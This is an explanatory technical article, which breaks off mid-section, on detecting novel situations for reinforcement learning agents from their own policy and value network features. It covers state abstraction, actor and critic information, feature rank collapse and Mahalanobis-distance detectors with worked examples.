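# Detecting novel situations from the internal features of reinforcement learning policies and value networks

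## How a trained agent's own network can be used to notice novelty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Developers train the agent under a limited range of conditions and then use it in settings that may differ. For example, a camera lens gets dirty, or a robot has to lift a heavier load than any it lifted in training. The agent gives no warning when this happens. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms return an action for any input, even when the action makes no sense.

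Novelty detection, or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, means deciding whether a situation differs from those the agent trained on. A monitor runs alongside the agent and raises an alarm when the situation is different. The response to the alarm depends on the application. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that parks at the side of the road. In *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026), the alarm switches control of a physical system to a second controller of a different type.

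A monitor can use information from inside the agent's own neural network, as well as from sources such as the raw camera image or a separate model of the environment. The network computes hundreds of intermediate numbers as it turns an image into an action, and the monitor can compare these with the numbers the same network produced under normal conditions.

### The agent and its network

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. For an agent playing this game, the *state* is everything at one moment that affects what happens next, including the positions of the ball and paddle, the ball's motion, and the remaining bricks. The *observation* is what the agent receives, which here is the picture on the screen. It can differ from the state because a single picture doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so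 developers often supply the last few frames together. The agent chooses an *action* (left, right or stay), the game gives a *reward* (points for a broken brick), and the cycle repeats until the game, or *episode*, ends. Papers in this field often use *s* for both the state and the observation.

A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, the discounted sum of all future rewards, in which a reward *k* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. A *value function* predicts the return from a given state. In Breakout, it should be high when the ball is about to slip behind the wall and break bricks from above, and low when the ball is falling out of the paddle's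 reach. Many agents have two networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts the return. Others have only a value network, which rates every available action, and they take the action with the highest rating.

These networks consist of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the one before. *Features* here means the activations of one chosen hidden layer for one observation, written f(s). The usual choice is the penultimate layer, the last hidden layer before the output. In the Atari agents of Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, f(s) is a list of 512 numbers. The actor turns them into action probabilities in one step:

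probability of action c = exp(w_c · f(s) + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · f(s) + b_k)

Each action c has its own list of 512 weights, w_c, and a constant, b_c. For each action, the formula multiplies the features by the weights and adds up the products and the constant. It then rescales the totals so that the probabilities of all the actions sum to one. The screen affects the action only through f(s), so two screens with identical features get identical action probabilities, however different they look to a person.

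### Building the monitor in five steps

The recipe is much the same across the literature, whichever score a paper favours.

1. **Freeze the agent.** Training stops and the weights stay fixed. If they kept changing, the same screen would give different features from one day to the next.
2. **Run it under normal conditions.** Haider and colleagues ran a robot-arm agent for 100 episodes. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a set of standard tests for novelty detectors, used thirty episodes of a simulated moon landing.
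3. **Record the features.** The stored values of f(s) form the *reference set*. (The detectors in those two papers store the states themselves; the procedure is otherwise the same.)
4. **Fit a score.** A *novelty score* is a number for each new observation, higher when its features look less like the reference set. It may be a Mahalanobis distance, a distance to the nearest stored neighbours, or a measure of uncertainty obtained by dropout.
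5. **Set a threshold.** Scores above it raise the alarm. Haider and colleagues placed it at the 99th percentile of scores from further normal episodes that they had kept out of the fitting.

Step five needs that separate data because scores tend to be too low on the data used to fit them. A threshold set on the same data would also be too low, so normal play would set off the alarm too often. Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the threshold from theory, which works to the extent that the features follow the bell-shaped distribution the theory assumes.

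The main attraction of the method is that it needs no examples of novelty, since nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. It depends instead on what counts as normal. For a robot policy, *SentryVLA* (2026) collects internal states only from demonstrations and successful runs. The reference set also needs to cover the whole episode. A Breakout screen with three bricks left looks nothing like the opening, so a reference set that held only openings would make every good game look novel by the end. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes a related problem in which detector scores drift during an episode even when nothing has gone wrong.

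A 99th-percentile threshold flags one normal observation in a hundred, so an agent that acts fifteen times a second would raise a false alarm about every seven seconds on average.

### What can change

Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. A sensory anomaly alters what the agent observes but not the environment itself, as dust on a lens does. A semantic anomaly alters how the environment responds to actions, as a change in gravity does. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) presented an early test suite that included both kinds. The suite changed physical parameters in tasks without images and corrupted observations in tasks with images.

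That sorting doesn't determine whether the change matters. Dust in a corner of the Breakout screen and dust over the ball's path are both sensory changes, but only the dust over the ball's path is likely to lower the agent's score. Three more terms help with this distinction.

A *task-relevant shift* is a change that makes the agent's usual behaviour earn less reward or become unsafe. For example, an agent that catches a ball near the edge of its paddle will miss it if the paddle shrinks to half its width.

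A *nuisance factor* is a property of the observation that doesn't affect which action is best, such as the background colour in Breakout. Changing it from black to blue alters thousands of pixels but not the best action.

A *dynamics shift* is a change in how the environment responds to actions. Suppose the paddle in Breakout begins to move a moment late. Each screen still looks normal, and the change shows only when the agent's actions are compared with what happens next. Haider and colleagues built an example in which a robot arm has to pick up a box that has become twenty times heavier. The observations include the positions and motions of the box and gripper but not the box's weight, so the change can't be detected until the two touch. The categories overlap, since a dynamics shift may or may not be task-relevant. A slightly late paddle, for example, might not affect the score.

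A monitor that examines one observation at a time can miss a dynamics shift until it leads the agent into unusual situations. Monitors that check whether each step follows predictably from the last can miss unfamiliar situations because, as Mittag and colleagues note in their work on transitions, an agent can end up in one while every step remains predictable.

### Novelty and failure

Haider and colleagues warn that a novelty alarm does not necessarily mean the agent is about to fail. Their evidence comes from running the frozen robot-arm agent for 100 episodes with the original box and 100 with the heavy one.

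| | Agent completes the task | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** (original box) | 99 | 1 |
| **Novel** (box 20 times heavier) | 82 | 18 |

All four cells contain at least one episode. The agent delivered the heavy box in 82 episodes even though the box was new to it, so an alarm in those episodes would have correctly detected novelty but wrongly predicted failure. The single failure with the original box is weak evidence for its cell, but any agent that is imperfect in training will eventually fail in familiar situations. For example, a Breakout agent that never learned to return a steep, fast ball will keep missing it on screens that look normal.

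The proportions depend heavily on the change. When the box was twice as large in each dimension, the agent succeeded 14 times and failed 86. The proportions also depend on what counts as failure. Haider and colleagues separately counted episodes in which the box fell to the floor or dropped onto the table from more than ten centimetres. With the heavy box, they counted 30 such episodes but only 18 failures to deliver it, so at least 12 "successful" episodes included a dangerous drop.

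*SAFE* (2025) trains a small classifier to predict directly whether a robot's task is failing. The classifier uses the final-layer activations of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Training it requires recorded failures. Novelty detection does not require them, but it estimates whether a situation is unfamiliar rather than whether the task is failing.

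### Measuring a detector

Suppose a monitor gives four normal Breakout screens the scores 1, 2, 3 and 7, and four novel screens the scores 4, 5, 8 and 9.

The *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen novel case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Here, the novel screen scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a novel and a normal screen, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Chance would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

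The *false alarm rate* (or false-positive rate) is the share of normal cases that score above the threshold. With the threshold at 6, one of the four normal screens, with a score of 7, sets off the alarm, so the rate is 25%. *Detection accuracy* is the share of all cases that the monitor classifies correctly. At the same threshold, it classifies three normal and two novel screens correctly, so its accuracy is five out of eight, or 62.5%. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 raises accuracy to 87.5% but does not change the AUROC.

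Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of normal and novel observations, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 50% accurate. One of their scores reached 50.3% when they showed a Breakout agent screens from Space Invaders. From that figure alone, we can't tell whether the features carried no trace of the change or the score ranked the screens well but the threshold was in the wrong place.

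A detector with a respectable AUROC can also raise too many false alarms to be useful. One detector that Haider and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.76 for the heavy box, but to catch 95% of the heavy-box steps, it would have raised an alarm on 86% of the normal ones. False alarms are a bigger problem when novel observations are rare. If ten observations in ten thousand are novel and the false alarm rate is 1%, a monitor that catches all ten will also raise about a hundred false alarms, so roughly one alarm in eleven will be real.

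In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues added noise to the lander's readings, blanked some of them out or shuffled them over time, and the best detector for each fault reached an AUROC of 0.998 or more. When they altered the physics only at moments when the main engine fired, the best detector reached 0.636. The detectors read states and actions, so these results indicate how hard the faults are to detect but don't measure the quality of an agent's features.

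### The case for the agent's own features

The idea goes back at least to Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), who estimated uncertainty from the agent's value network in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that this could help separate familiar inputs from novel ones. Part of the appeal is convenience, since the agent already computes its features in order to act and the monitor needs no second large model. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) makes this case for robots. It uses a simple linear readout of a policy's activations to estimate how far a task has progressed, and needs neither recorded failures nor an outside model. The saving in running time can be modest, though. In the transition experiments of Mittag and colleagues, a separate ensemble of models that predicted the next state took only 222 microseconds per step. Those models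 worked on fairly compact descriptions of the state, and full camera images would presumably take much longer.

One reason to use a trained agent's features to detect novelty is that they might reflect what matters to its decisions. In Breakout, the ball covers a handful of pixels and the background covers thousands, so a monitor that compared raw screens would respond mostly to the background. Training pushes the agent's network to respond to the ball. A distance between features could then give the ball appropriate weight without anyone specifying it.

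Whether this happens has to be tested, and a recent test on driving software is discouraging. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) measured how unusual a planner's internal image and scene features were, and checked whether unusual features went with bad plans. The features predicted bad plans at close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.526. A classifier trained on labelled errors reached 0.844, but it read a later, planning-specific layer, so the layer as well as the labels may explain the gap. A classifier that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path, with no internal features, reached 0.900. In a second system, which maps road lanes, unusual features did go with errors, with an AUROC of up to 0.729. Neither system is a reinforcement learning agent, and a planned path is a much richer output than Breakout's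 three action probabilities, so I would not assume the result fully applies to such agents. It does mean that a monitor built on features should have to beat one built on inputs and outputs.

An agent's features may omit information it never needed. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that feature distances in image classifiers measure whether the network's response is unusual, not whether the input is. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance on its features separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the network had never had to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. An agent that learns only from reward may have similar gaps. If a change does not alter f(s), no score computed from f(s) can detect it,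 whatever the formula or threshold.

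## What training for control keeps and discards

No novelty score computed from an agent's features can detect a change that leaves those features unaltered. If f(s) is the agent's features for an observation s, and g is any rule that turns features into a score, then s gets the score g(f(s)), so two observations with the same features get the same score.

1. Suppose two observations have the same features: f(s₁) = f(s₂).
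2. Applying g to both sides gives the same score: g(f(s₁)) = g(f(s₂)).

This holds even if g is a second neural network trained on millions of examples. It also holds for a monitor that uses features from several steps at once, since two episodes with the same sequence of features get the same score. If a new background in Breakout left the features of every screen unchanged, every possible score would have an AUROC of 0.5.

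The proof covers only scores that depend on f(s) alone. A monitor that also reads the raw image or an earlier layer may still distinguish the two observations, because the network may not discard their difference until a later layer. Dropout in earlier layers is another exception, because it makes f(s) vary between runs.

The proof also requires the features to be identical. A Mahalanobis distance measures how far features lie from their mean, in units of the data's spread in each direction. If normal features have a standard deviation of only 0.01 in some direction, a shift of 0.1 in that direction counts as ten standard deviations. Even a small remaining difference can therefore be enough for detection, so it matters a lot whether training removes a difference completely or only shrinks it.

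### Differences an agent can afford to lose

The theory of state abstraction deals with which situations an agent can treat as the same. An abstraction sorts states into groups, and the agent ignores all differences within a group. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought earlier proposals into one scheme. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states.) *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the scheme's five types of abstraction and applies three of them to a small grid world.

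| What the abstraction preserves | Two states may share a group if | Variables kept in the grid world |
|---|---|---|
| The one-step model | each action gives the same reward and the same chances of reaching each group | not reported |
| Values under every policy | each action has the same expected return, whatever policy follows | not reported |
| Optimal values | each action has the same expected return if the agent plays optimally afterwards | colour, x, y |
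| The best action and its value | they have the same best action, with the same return | x, y |
| The best action only | they have the same best action | x |

The conditions get weaker from top to bottom, so the groups can get larger and the agent can discard more.

A state in the grid world consists of a position (x and y), a colour and a counter. One action only advances the colour, with a penalty that rises with the current colour. The colour therefore affects that action's value, so an abstraction that preserves the optimal value of every action has to keep it. But advancing the colour is never the best action, so an agent that needs only the best action and its value can ignore colour. The y position affects the remaining return but not which action is best, so the last abstraction drops it too. None of the three keeps the counter. A monitor that received only the groups in the last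 row could not detect a change in colour, counter or vertical position.

Walsh and colleagues explain that an agent that plans or learns values using only the best-action groups can end up with a poor policy, whereas the other four abstractions are safe for planning. Once training is finished, however, the actor only needs to pick the right action, so the last row is enough. In the platform game CoinRun, for instance, if the coin is always at the far right, an agent can do well without representing the coin at all.

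A value network that rates every action has to keep more information. If its ratings are accurate, it must separate any two states in which some action has a different optimal value, even if the agent would never take that action. A critic that predicts a single return for each state must separate states with different returns, but it may merge states that have the same return and call for different actions.

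Exact matches are rare in camera images. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) study approximate abstractions because exact ones offer little in environments where no two situations are quite alike. A neural network presumably abstracts approximately too, since it can give equivalent screens similar but not identical features.

### The smallest representation that still works

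*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives an extreme example of this. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Its observation includes the specifications for the current line, the parts on the line and the part being inspected. A correct decision earns more reward than a mistake. The episode ends when the agent accepts a defective part or has inspected every part. Each *level* of the task has its own specifications, number of parts and part order.

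They define an *optimal representation* by two conditions. The best possible output layer on top of it must perform as well as the best possible complete network, and no representation that meets this condition may use fewer distinct points. For the actor, two points are enough:

f(s) = z₀ if the agent should accept the part, and z₁ if it should reject it.

Suppose the agent has only inspected squares and circles, and a triangle arrives. Its features are z₀ if it meets its specification, the same as a good square's, and z₁ if it doesn't. The features don't encode the shape, the size or the number of parts still to come, so any novelty score computed from them has only two possible values, and the reference set already contains both.

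A change can still be detectable from the features, but only over many parts. If a machine fault raises the share of defective parts from 10% to 40%, each part's score still looks familiar, but a monitor that counted how often the features were at z₁ would find about forty cases in a hundred parts instead of ten. Similarly, Garcin and colleagues prove that when levels differ in their defect rates, even the optimal actor representation carries some information about the level. This is a weak argument for monitoring features, however, because counting the agent's rejections would give the same result.

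The critic's optimal representation needs one point for each possible value. Suppose each correct decision earns a reward of 1, the agent makes no mistakes and there is no discounting. The value of a state is then the number of parts left to inspect. A critic trained on lines of up to five parts has five points, for the values 1 to 5. A line of eight parts starts at a value of 8, which isn't in the reference set, so a monitor could detect it if the critic values the longer line correctly. A line of five triangles passes through the same five points as a line of five squares, so the monitor would miss the triangles.

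The critic's points don't show whether the current part is defective. An actor that received only these points could do no better than to reject every part, which at least avoids ending the episode early. So neither representation contains all the information in the other, and switching between them could make a monitor better or worse.

### What actors and critics keep in practice

Real networks aren't forced to use as few points as possible. To find out what they do keep, Garcin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Each agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps. The main algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which discourages large changes to the actor's action probabilities in each update. They trained one version in which the actor and critic shared every layer except their outputs, and another in which each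 had its own network.

The comparison uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If X and Y are independent, their mutual information is zero. If an agent plays two equally common levels and its features always identify which one it is in, the features and the level have one bit of mutual information.

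The figures below give the change that came from using separate networks instead of a shared one.

| Information measured | What a high value makes possible | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and training level | telling which level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Features and value | predicting the reward still to come in the episode | +37% | +41% |
| Two consecutive sets of features and the action between them | working out which action the agent took | +23% | −48% |
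| Features at one step and at the next | telling consecutive steps from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a large network, so Garcin and colleagues estimated them from samples. After training, they ran each agent on its training levels and drew 4,096 time steps, using only even-numbered steps so that no observation could be both a "current" and a "next" one. Their estimator uses the distance from each sample to its third-nearest neighbour. Roughly, the estimate for level information is high if steps with similar features tend to come from the same level. Other numbers of neighbours and distance measures gave broadly similar results.

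Most of the table fits the assembly line example. Whether one part is defective doesn't predict whether the next one is, and the actor lost almost all of its information about adjacent steps. The number of parts left at one step nearly determines the number left at the next, and the critic's information about adjacent steps rose by 324%. These changes are relative, so even a 324% rise could be small in absolute terms if the starting value was small.

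The 37% rise in the actor's value information is more surprising, because an actor with its own network is no longer trained directly to predict value. The rise seems to come from the observations, which contained more value information when the networks were separate. The actor's features captured almost the same share of it in both cases (89.3% with a shared network and 90.1% with a separate one). The critic's predictions guide the actor's updates, and Garcin and colleagues conclude that this guidance steers the agent towards situations that are informative about value.

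Critic features might therefore be better than actor features at detecting some shifts, such as a new level layout or an unusual sequence of events. The experiments did not test novelty detection, however. They measured information about familiar levels, and features that separate 200 training levels might still fail to distinguish a new level from an old one. Actor features might be better at detecting other changes, such as a paddle that has stopped responding properly, because pairs of them carry more information about which action the agent took.

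There is also a conflict between what helps the agent and what might help the monitor. Garcin and colleagues show that an actor's drop in return from its training levels to the full range of levels is at most

D × √(2 × I / number of training levels),

where D is the width of the range of possible returns and I is the mutual information between the actor's features and the training level. With 200 levels, features that identify every level perfectly have I = ln 200, or about 5.3, so the drop could be as large as 0.23 D. Halving the information lowers the limit to 0.16 D. Developers who want an agent that copes with new levels therefore have a reason to remove information that a monitor might use to recognise those levels as new.

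### Loss of feature rank

Features can lose information because the task doesn't require it, but they can also lose information the agent needs, as a side effect of how reinforcement learning trains networks.

The *feature rank* is roughly the number of independent directions in which an agent's features vary. Researchers record the features for many observations in a table, with one row per observation, and calculate the rank from the table's singular values, which measure the size of the features along each independent direction. A network with 512 features can have a rank of up to 512. If its rank is 20, its features for all those observations lie close to a 20-dimensional subspace.

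Papers calculate the rank in different ways, so their numbers aren't interchangeable. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count how many of the largest singular values are needed to reach 99% of the sum of all of them. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, do the same with the squared values. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, count the values above a fixed cut-off, after adjusting for the number of observations. For singular values of 10, 3, 1 and 0.1, the first method gives a rank of 3, the second gives 2, and the third gives 3 if the cut-off is 0.5. If all four values shrink a hundredfold, the first two ranks stay the same but the third falls to 0, so only the third method can detect that all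 the features are shrinking towards zero.

Kumar and colleagues found the decline in value networks. When they trained Atari agents on a fixed set of recorded games, only 20 to 100 of the 512 directions were still active at the end, and four times as much data did not prevent this. They identified *bootstrapping* as the cause, in which a value network learns from targets that include its own earlier predictions. The rank did not collapse when they instead trained the network on the returns that had actually followed each state. With bootstrapping, it fell even when they reset the network to random weights before each round of fitting, so a bad start or a long history of changing targets could not explain the decline.

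Lyle and colleagues found that, among agents that learned by playing, the rank fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may play for a long time without scoring. The rank stayed higher in Pong, which gives frequent rewards. This is roughly what one would expect if networks learn to tell states apart mainly through reward.

Actors are affected as well. Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents and saw the actor's rank fall in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight set-ups with simulated robots. In some runs it collapsed completely. Every unit in the penultimate layer then gave zero for every observation, so f(s) = 0, and the formula for the action probabilities reduces to

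probability of action c = exp(b_c) / Σ_k exp(b_k).

The features f(s) retain no information about the observation, so any score that uses them is constant. The agent chooses among its actions almost at random on every screen.

Partial loss is a more realistic worry, because an agent in that condition also collapses in performance and nobody would knowingly deploy it. Moalla and colleagues report that features deteriorate gradually before they collapse. In Atari, problems seem to begin when the rank falls to single digits, although they say the exact threshold is hard to identify. Sharing a network between actor and critic helped in games with frequent rewards but made the problems worse in Gravitar, where rewards are sparse. Their networks were fairly small and had no normalisation layers, so larger modern networks may behave differently.

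All three papers study rank because of its effect on learning, but its effect on novelty detection is less clear. A low rank means that normal observations occupy few directions in feature space. If novel observations fall within the same directions, the detector has little information to distinguish them. But if they move the features even slightly outside those directions, they should stand out more, because a Mahalanobis distance magnifies movement in directions where normal features hardly vary. A unit that is always zero on normal screens might also activate on a strange one. Measuring the rank on the reference set takes little compute and would catch a total collapse, but it can't determine which of these two outcomes a given change will produce.

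### Leftovers

The two-point actor is a limit that training permits, but ordinary training has no term that pushes a network all the way there. The Breakout agent from earlier has 512 features and three actions. Adding a vector v to the features changes the total for action c by w_c · v, and the action probabilities stay the same if all three totals change by the same amount. The change for "left" must therefore equal the change for "right", and both must equal the change for "stay". These two conditions on v leave at least 510 dimensions in which the features can change without affecting what the agent does.

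The background colour, the score display or the number of bricks left could leave traces in the network's features. A network starts with random weights that mix everything on the screen, and training for reward does not directly push it to remove traces that do no harm. Even after their features had shrunk, the value networks that Kumar and colleagues measured kept 20 to 100 directions. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so 18 directions would be enough to produce all the action ratings.

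The Procgen agents provide direct evidence that features keep information the agent doesn't need for control. Garcin and colleagues estimated how much information the features held about the level, as a share of the level information in the observations. For PPO with separate networks, this share was about 52% for the actor and about 88% for the critic. Not all of the actor's 52% is surplus, because the best action partly depends on the level. The estimator also sometimes underestimates the information in raw images, which would make both shares too high. Even so, the actor's features hold much more than the action alone.

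The training algorithm also makes a large difference. Phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO, periodically trains the actor's network to predict value as well. Its actor kept about 76% of the level information and its critic about 82%, so the wide gap seen under PPO nearly disappeared. Other added objectives can also change what an actor keeps.

Leftover information in the features is useful to a monitor because it may reveal a change that the agent's decisions ignore. It also makes the monitor unreliable, because the same spare dimensions can respond to a harmless new background and set off a false alarm. The reward doesn't determine which leftover information remains or how strongly the features encode it, so two agents could choose the same action on every screen and still differ in which changes their features register.

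## Mahalanobis distance on policy features

A policy that chooses among a fixed set of actions works much like an image classifier, since it assigns a picture to "left", "right" or "stay". Zhang and colleagues used this similarity to adapt a detector from classification to reinforcement learning. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* credits the classifier version to Lee and colleagues (2018), who modelled the features of each class with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They used distance from those distributions to detect unfamiliar inputs and adversarial ones, which are altered slightly to fool the network. In the reinforcement learning version, the agent's actions serve as the class labels, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

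For each action c, the method takes the N_c reference screens on which the agent chose c and computes the mean of their features and their covariance matrix:

μ_c = (1/N_c) × sum of f(s_i)

C_c = (1/N_c) × sum of (f(s_i) − μ_c)(f(s_i) − μ_c)ᵀ

The covariance matrix records how much the features vary in each direction and how they vary together. A new screen s then gets a squared Mahalanobis distance to each action, and its novelty score is the smallest of them:

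D_c²(s) = (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ C_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

M(s) = the minimum of D_c²(s) over all actions c

A Breakout screen therefore counts as normal if its features resemble those of typical screens for at least one action ("left", "right" or "stay").

The alarm threshold comes from the theoretical distribution of the squared distance. If p features follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of p squared independent standard normal variables. With two features, the squared distance exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time, so a monitor with that threshold should give a false alarm on 5% of normal screens.

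### What the distance adds to the action probabilities

According to *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection*, some early work on novelty in reinforcement learning used the entropy of the action probabilities that the agent already outputs. This entropy is high when the agent is undecided. The approach is incomplete, as a short derivation shows.

Suppose the features for each action really are Gaussian, all the actions share one covariance matrix C, and the agent takes action c in a proportion β_c of cases. Bayes' rule gives

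probability of c given f ∝ β_c × exp(−½ (f − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ_c)).

Multiplying out the exponent gives three terms:

−½ fᵀC⁻¹f + μ_cᵀC⁻¹f − ½ μ_cᵀC⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every action, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The remaining terms have the same form as the policy's output layer, w_c · f + b_c, with w_c = C⁻¹μ_c and b_c = log β_c − ½ μ_cᵀC⁻¹μ_c. An ordinary policy network is therefore consistent with the Gaussian assumption, although this doesn't prove its features are Gaussian.

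The term that cancels grows as the features move away from everything the agent has seen. In an example with one feature, f, and two equally common actions, f has a mean of −3 for "left" and +3 for "right", with a variance of 1 for each action. The probability of "right" is then 1/(1 + exp(−6f)). At f = 3, a typical "right" screen, the agent is almost certain. At f = 30, far outside its experience, it is even more certain, so its entropy is lower. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the "right" mean, however, rises from 0 at f = 3 to 27², or 729, at f = 30.

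With a separate covariance matrix for each action, the first term no longer cancels and the match with the output layer is only approximate. Taking the minimum distance over actions also means that a single action with widely spread features can make novel screens look normal. Suppose the agent stays put in many kinds of situation, so that the feature has a variance of 100 for "stay" but only 1 for "left". A screen that lies 10 units from both means has a squared distance of 100 to "left" and 1 to "stay", so the minimum is 1. A full Gaussian likelihood would partly correct for this, because it gives a lower density to a wider distribution, but the Mahalanobis distance omits this correction.

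The labels can also be fairly arbitrary. When the ball is far away and moving upwards, the paddle's movement may hardly matter, and the agent may give all three actions nearly the same probability. Similar screens then end up in different groups, and the groups overlap.

### Directions in which features hardly vary

Take two features that are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero. The first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.01. The squared distance is

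D² = f₁²/4 + f₂²/0.01.

A shift of 1 along the first axis gives a squared distance of 0.25, far below the threshold of 5.99. The same shift along the second axis gives 100. To reach the threshold, the features have to move about 4.9 along the first axis but only about 0.24 along the second.

A shift of a given size therefore increases the distance most when it is along a low-variance direction. On normal screens, low-variance directions contribute no more than the others, because each direction adds 1 to the squared distance on average.

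Dividing by variance weakens one of the main hopes for monitoring an agent's features, which is that training would make the distance sensitive to what matters in the task. A feature's variance under normal conditions doesn't measure how much the agent's choice depends on that feature. In Breakout, the ball is in a different place on nearly every screen, so any feature that tracks it will have a high variance, and an odd ball position adds little to the distance. The background was black on every reference screen. If the network's features carry some trace of background colour, that trace hardly varied in the reference set, so a blue background can produce an enormous distance even though the colour doesn't affect the best action.

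The same sensitivity to quiet (low-variance) directions can also help, by revealing changes that the agent's decisions ignore.

### Reducing 512 features to 50

A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, and the method needs one matrix per action. Zhang and colleagues first reduce the features to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the coordinates along the directions of greatest variance. Each matrix then has 1,275 distinct entries, and the 95% threshold for 50 dimensions is 67.5.

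The number of screens per action still matters, because errors in an estimated covariance matrix raise the scores of new normal screens. For Gaussian features, a new normal screen has an average squared distance of

p(n² − 1) / (n(n − p − 2)),

where n is the number of reference screens for that action (and the covariance estimate divides by n − 1). With 50 dimensions and 1,000 screens, the average is 52.7, close to the ideal 50. With 100 screens, it is 104, well above the threshold of 67.5. If the agent took some action only a hundred times while the reference set was being recorded, most new screens for that action will set off the alarm unless they happen to lie close to another action's mean.

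PCA makes the estimates more stable, but it discards the directions with the least variance. In the two-axis example, reducing the features to one dimension would keep the first axis and drop the second, so the shift that scored 100 would score zero. The number of dimensions kept therefore affects which changes the monitor can detect. With few dimensions, the monitor may miss a new background that shows up only in low-variance directions, but keeping many may make it raise an alarm at every trace of change in those directions.

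### The robust version

Means and covariances are sensitive to extreme values. If 99 readings have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, adding one reading of 50 raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to about 5.1. A new reading of 5 would have been five standard deviations from the mean, but is now less than one away, so it no longer stands out as an outlier.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also test a robust version that replaces the ordinary estimates with the *minimum covariance determinant*. This method searches for the h of the n reference points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and computes the mean and covariance from those points. The determinant measures the volume the points spread over, so the chosen points form the most compact group.

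Checking every possible group would take far too long. Towards Data Science's *Robust Covariance for Anomaly Detection* describes the usual shortcut:

1. Draw many random groups of p + 1 points each (51 points if there are 50 dimensions).
2. Compute the mean and covariance of each group, and use them to measure the distance to every point in the reference set.
3. Keep the h nearest points and recompute the mean and covariance from them.
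4. Repeat the measuring and recomputing once more, then discard all but the most compact candidates.
5. Run the remaining candidates until they stop changing, and keep the one with the smallest determinant.

This works well when the extreme points are errors, but an agent's reference set may contain few errors and plenty of rare, legitimate situations. If 80% of the reference screens show a mostly intact wall and 20% show the last few bricks, the most compact group may leave out all the late screens. The robust score would then flag the end of every good game as novel.

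### Fitting the detector during training

Zhang and colleagues also describe an online version for agents that are still training, whose features therefore keep changing. It re-estimates the means and covariances from a moving window of recent data and uses two detectors rather than one.

It is hard to choose which recent observations a detector should learn from when it keeps refitting itself. Suppose it uses a single Gaussian feature, flags the most extreme 5% of screens, and refits only to the rest. If no screen is novel, every flag is a false alarm. Cutting off both tails reduces the standard deviation by about 13%, which tightens the threshold and raises the false alarm rate to 8.8%. After another refit it is 11.3%. Refitting to every screen would avoid this, but a lasting fault would then gradually enter the window of recent screens and start to count as normal.

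### Where the Gaussian assumptions fail

The theoretical threshold is correct only if features are Gaussian around each action's mean, the covariance matrix has an inverse, and the minimum over actions follows the same distribution as a single distance. Each of these conditions can fail in an ordinary policy network.

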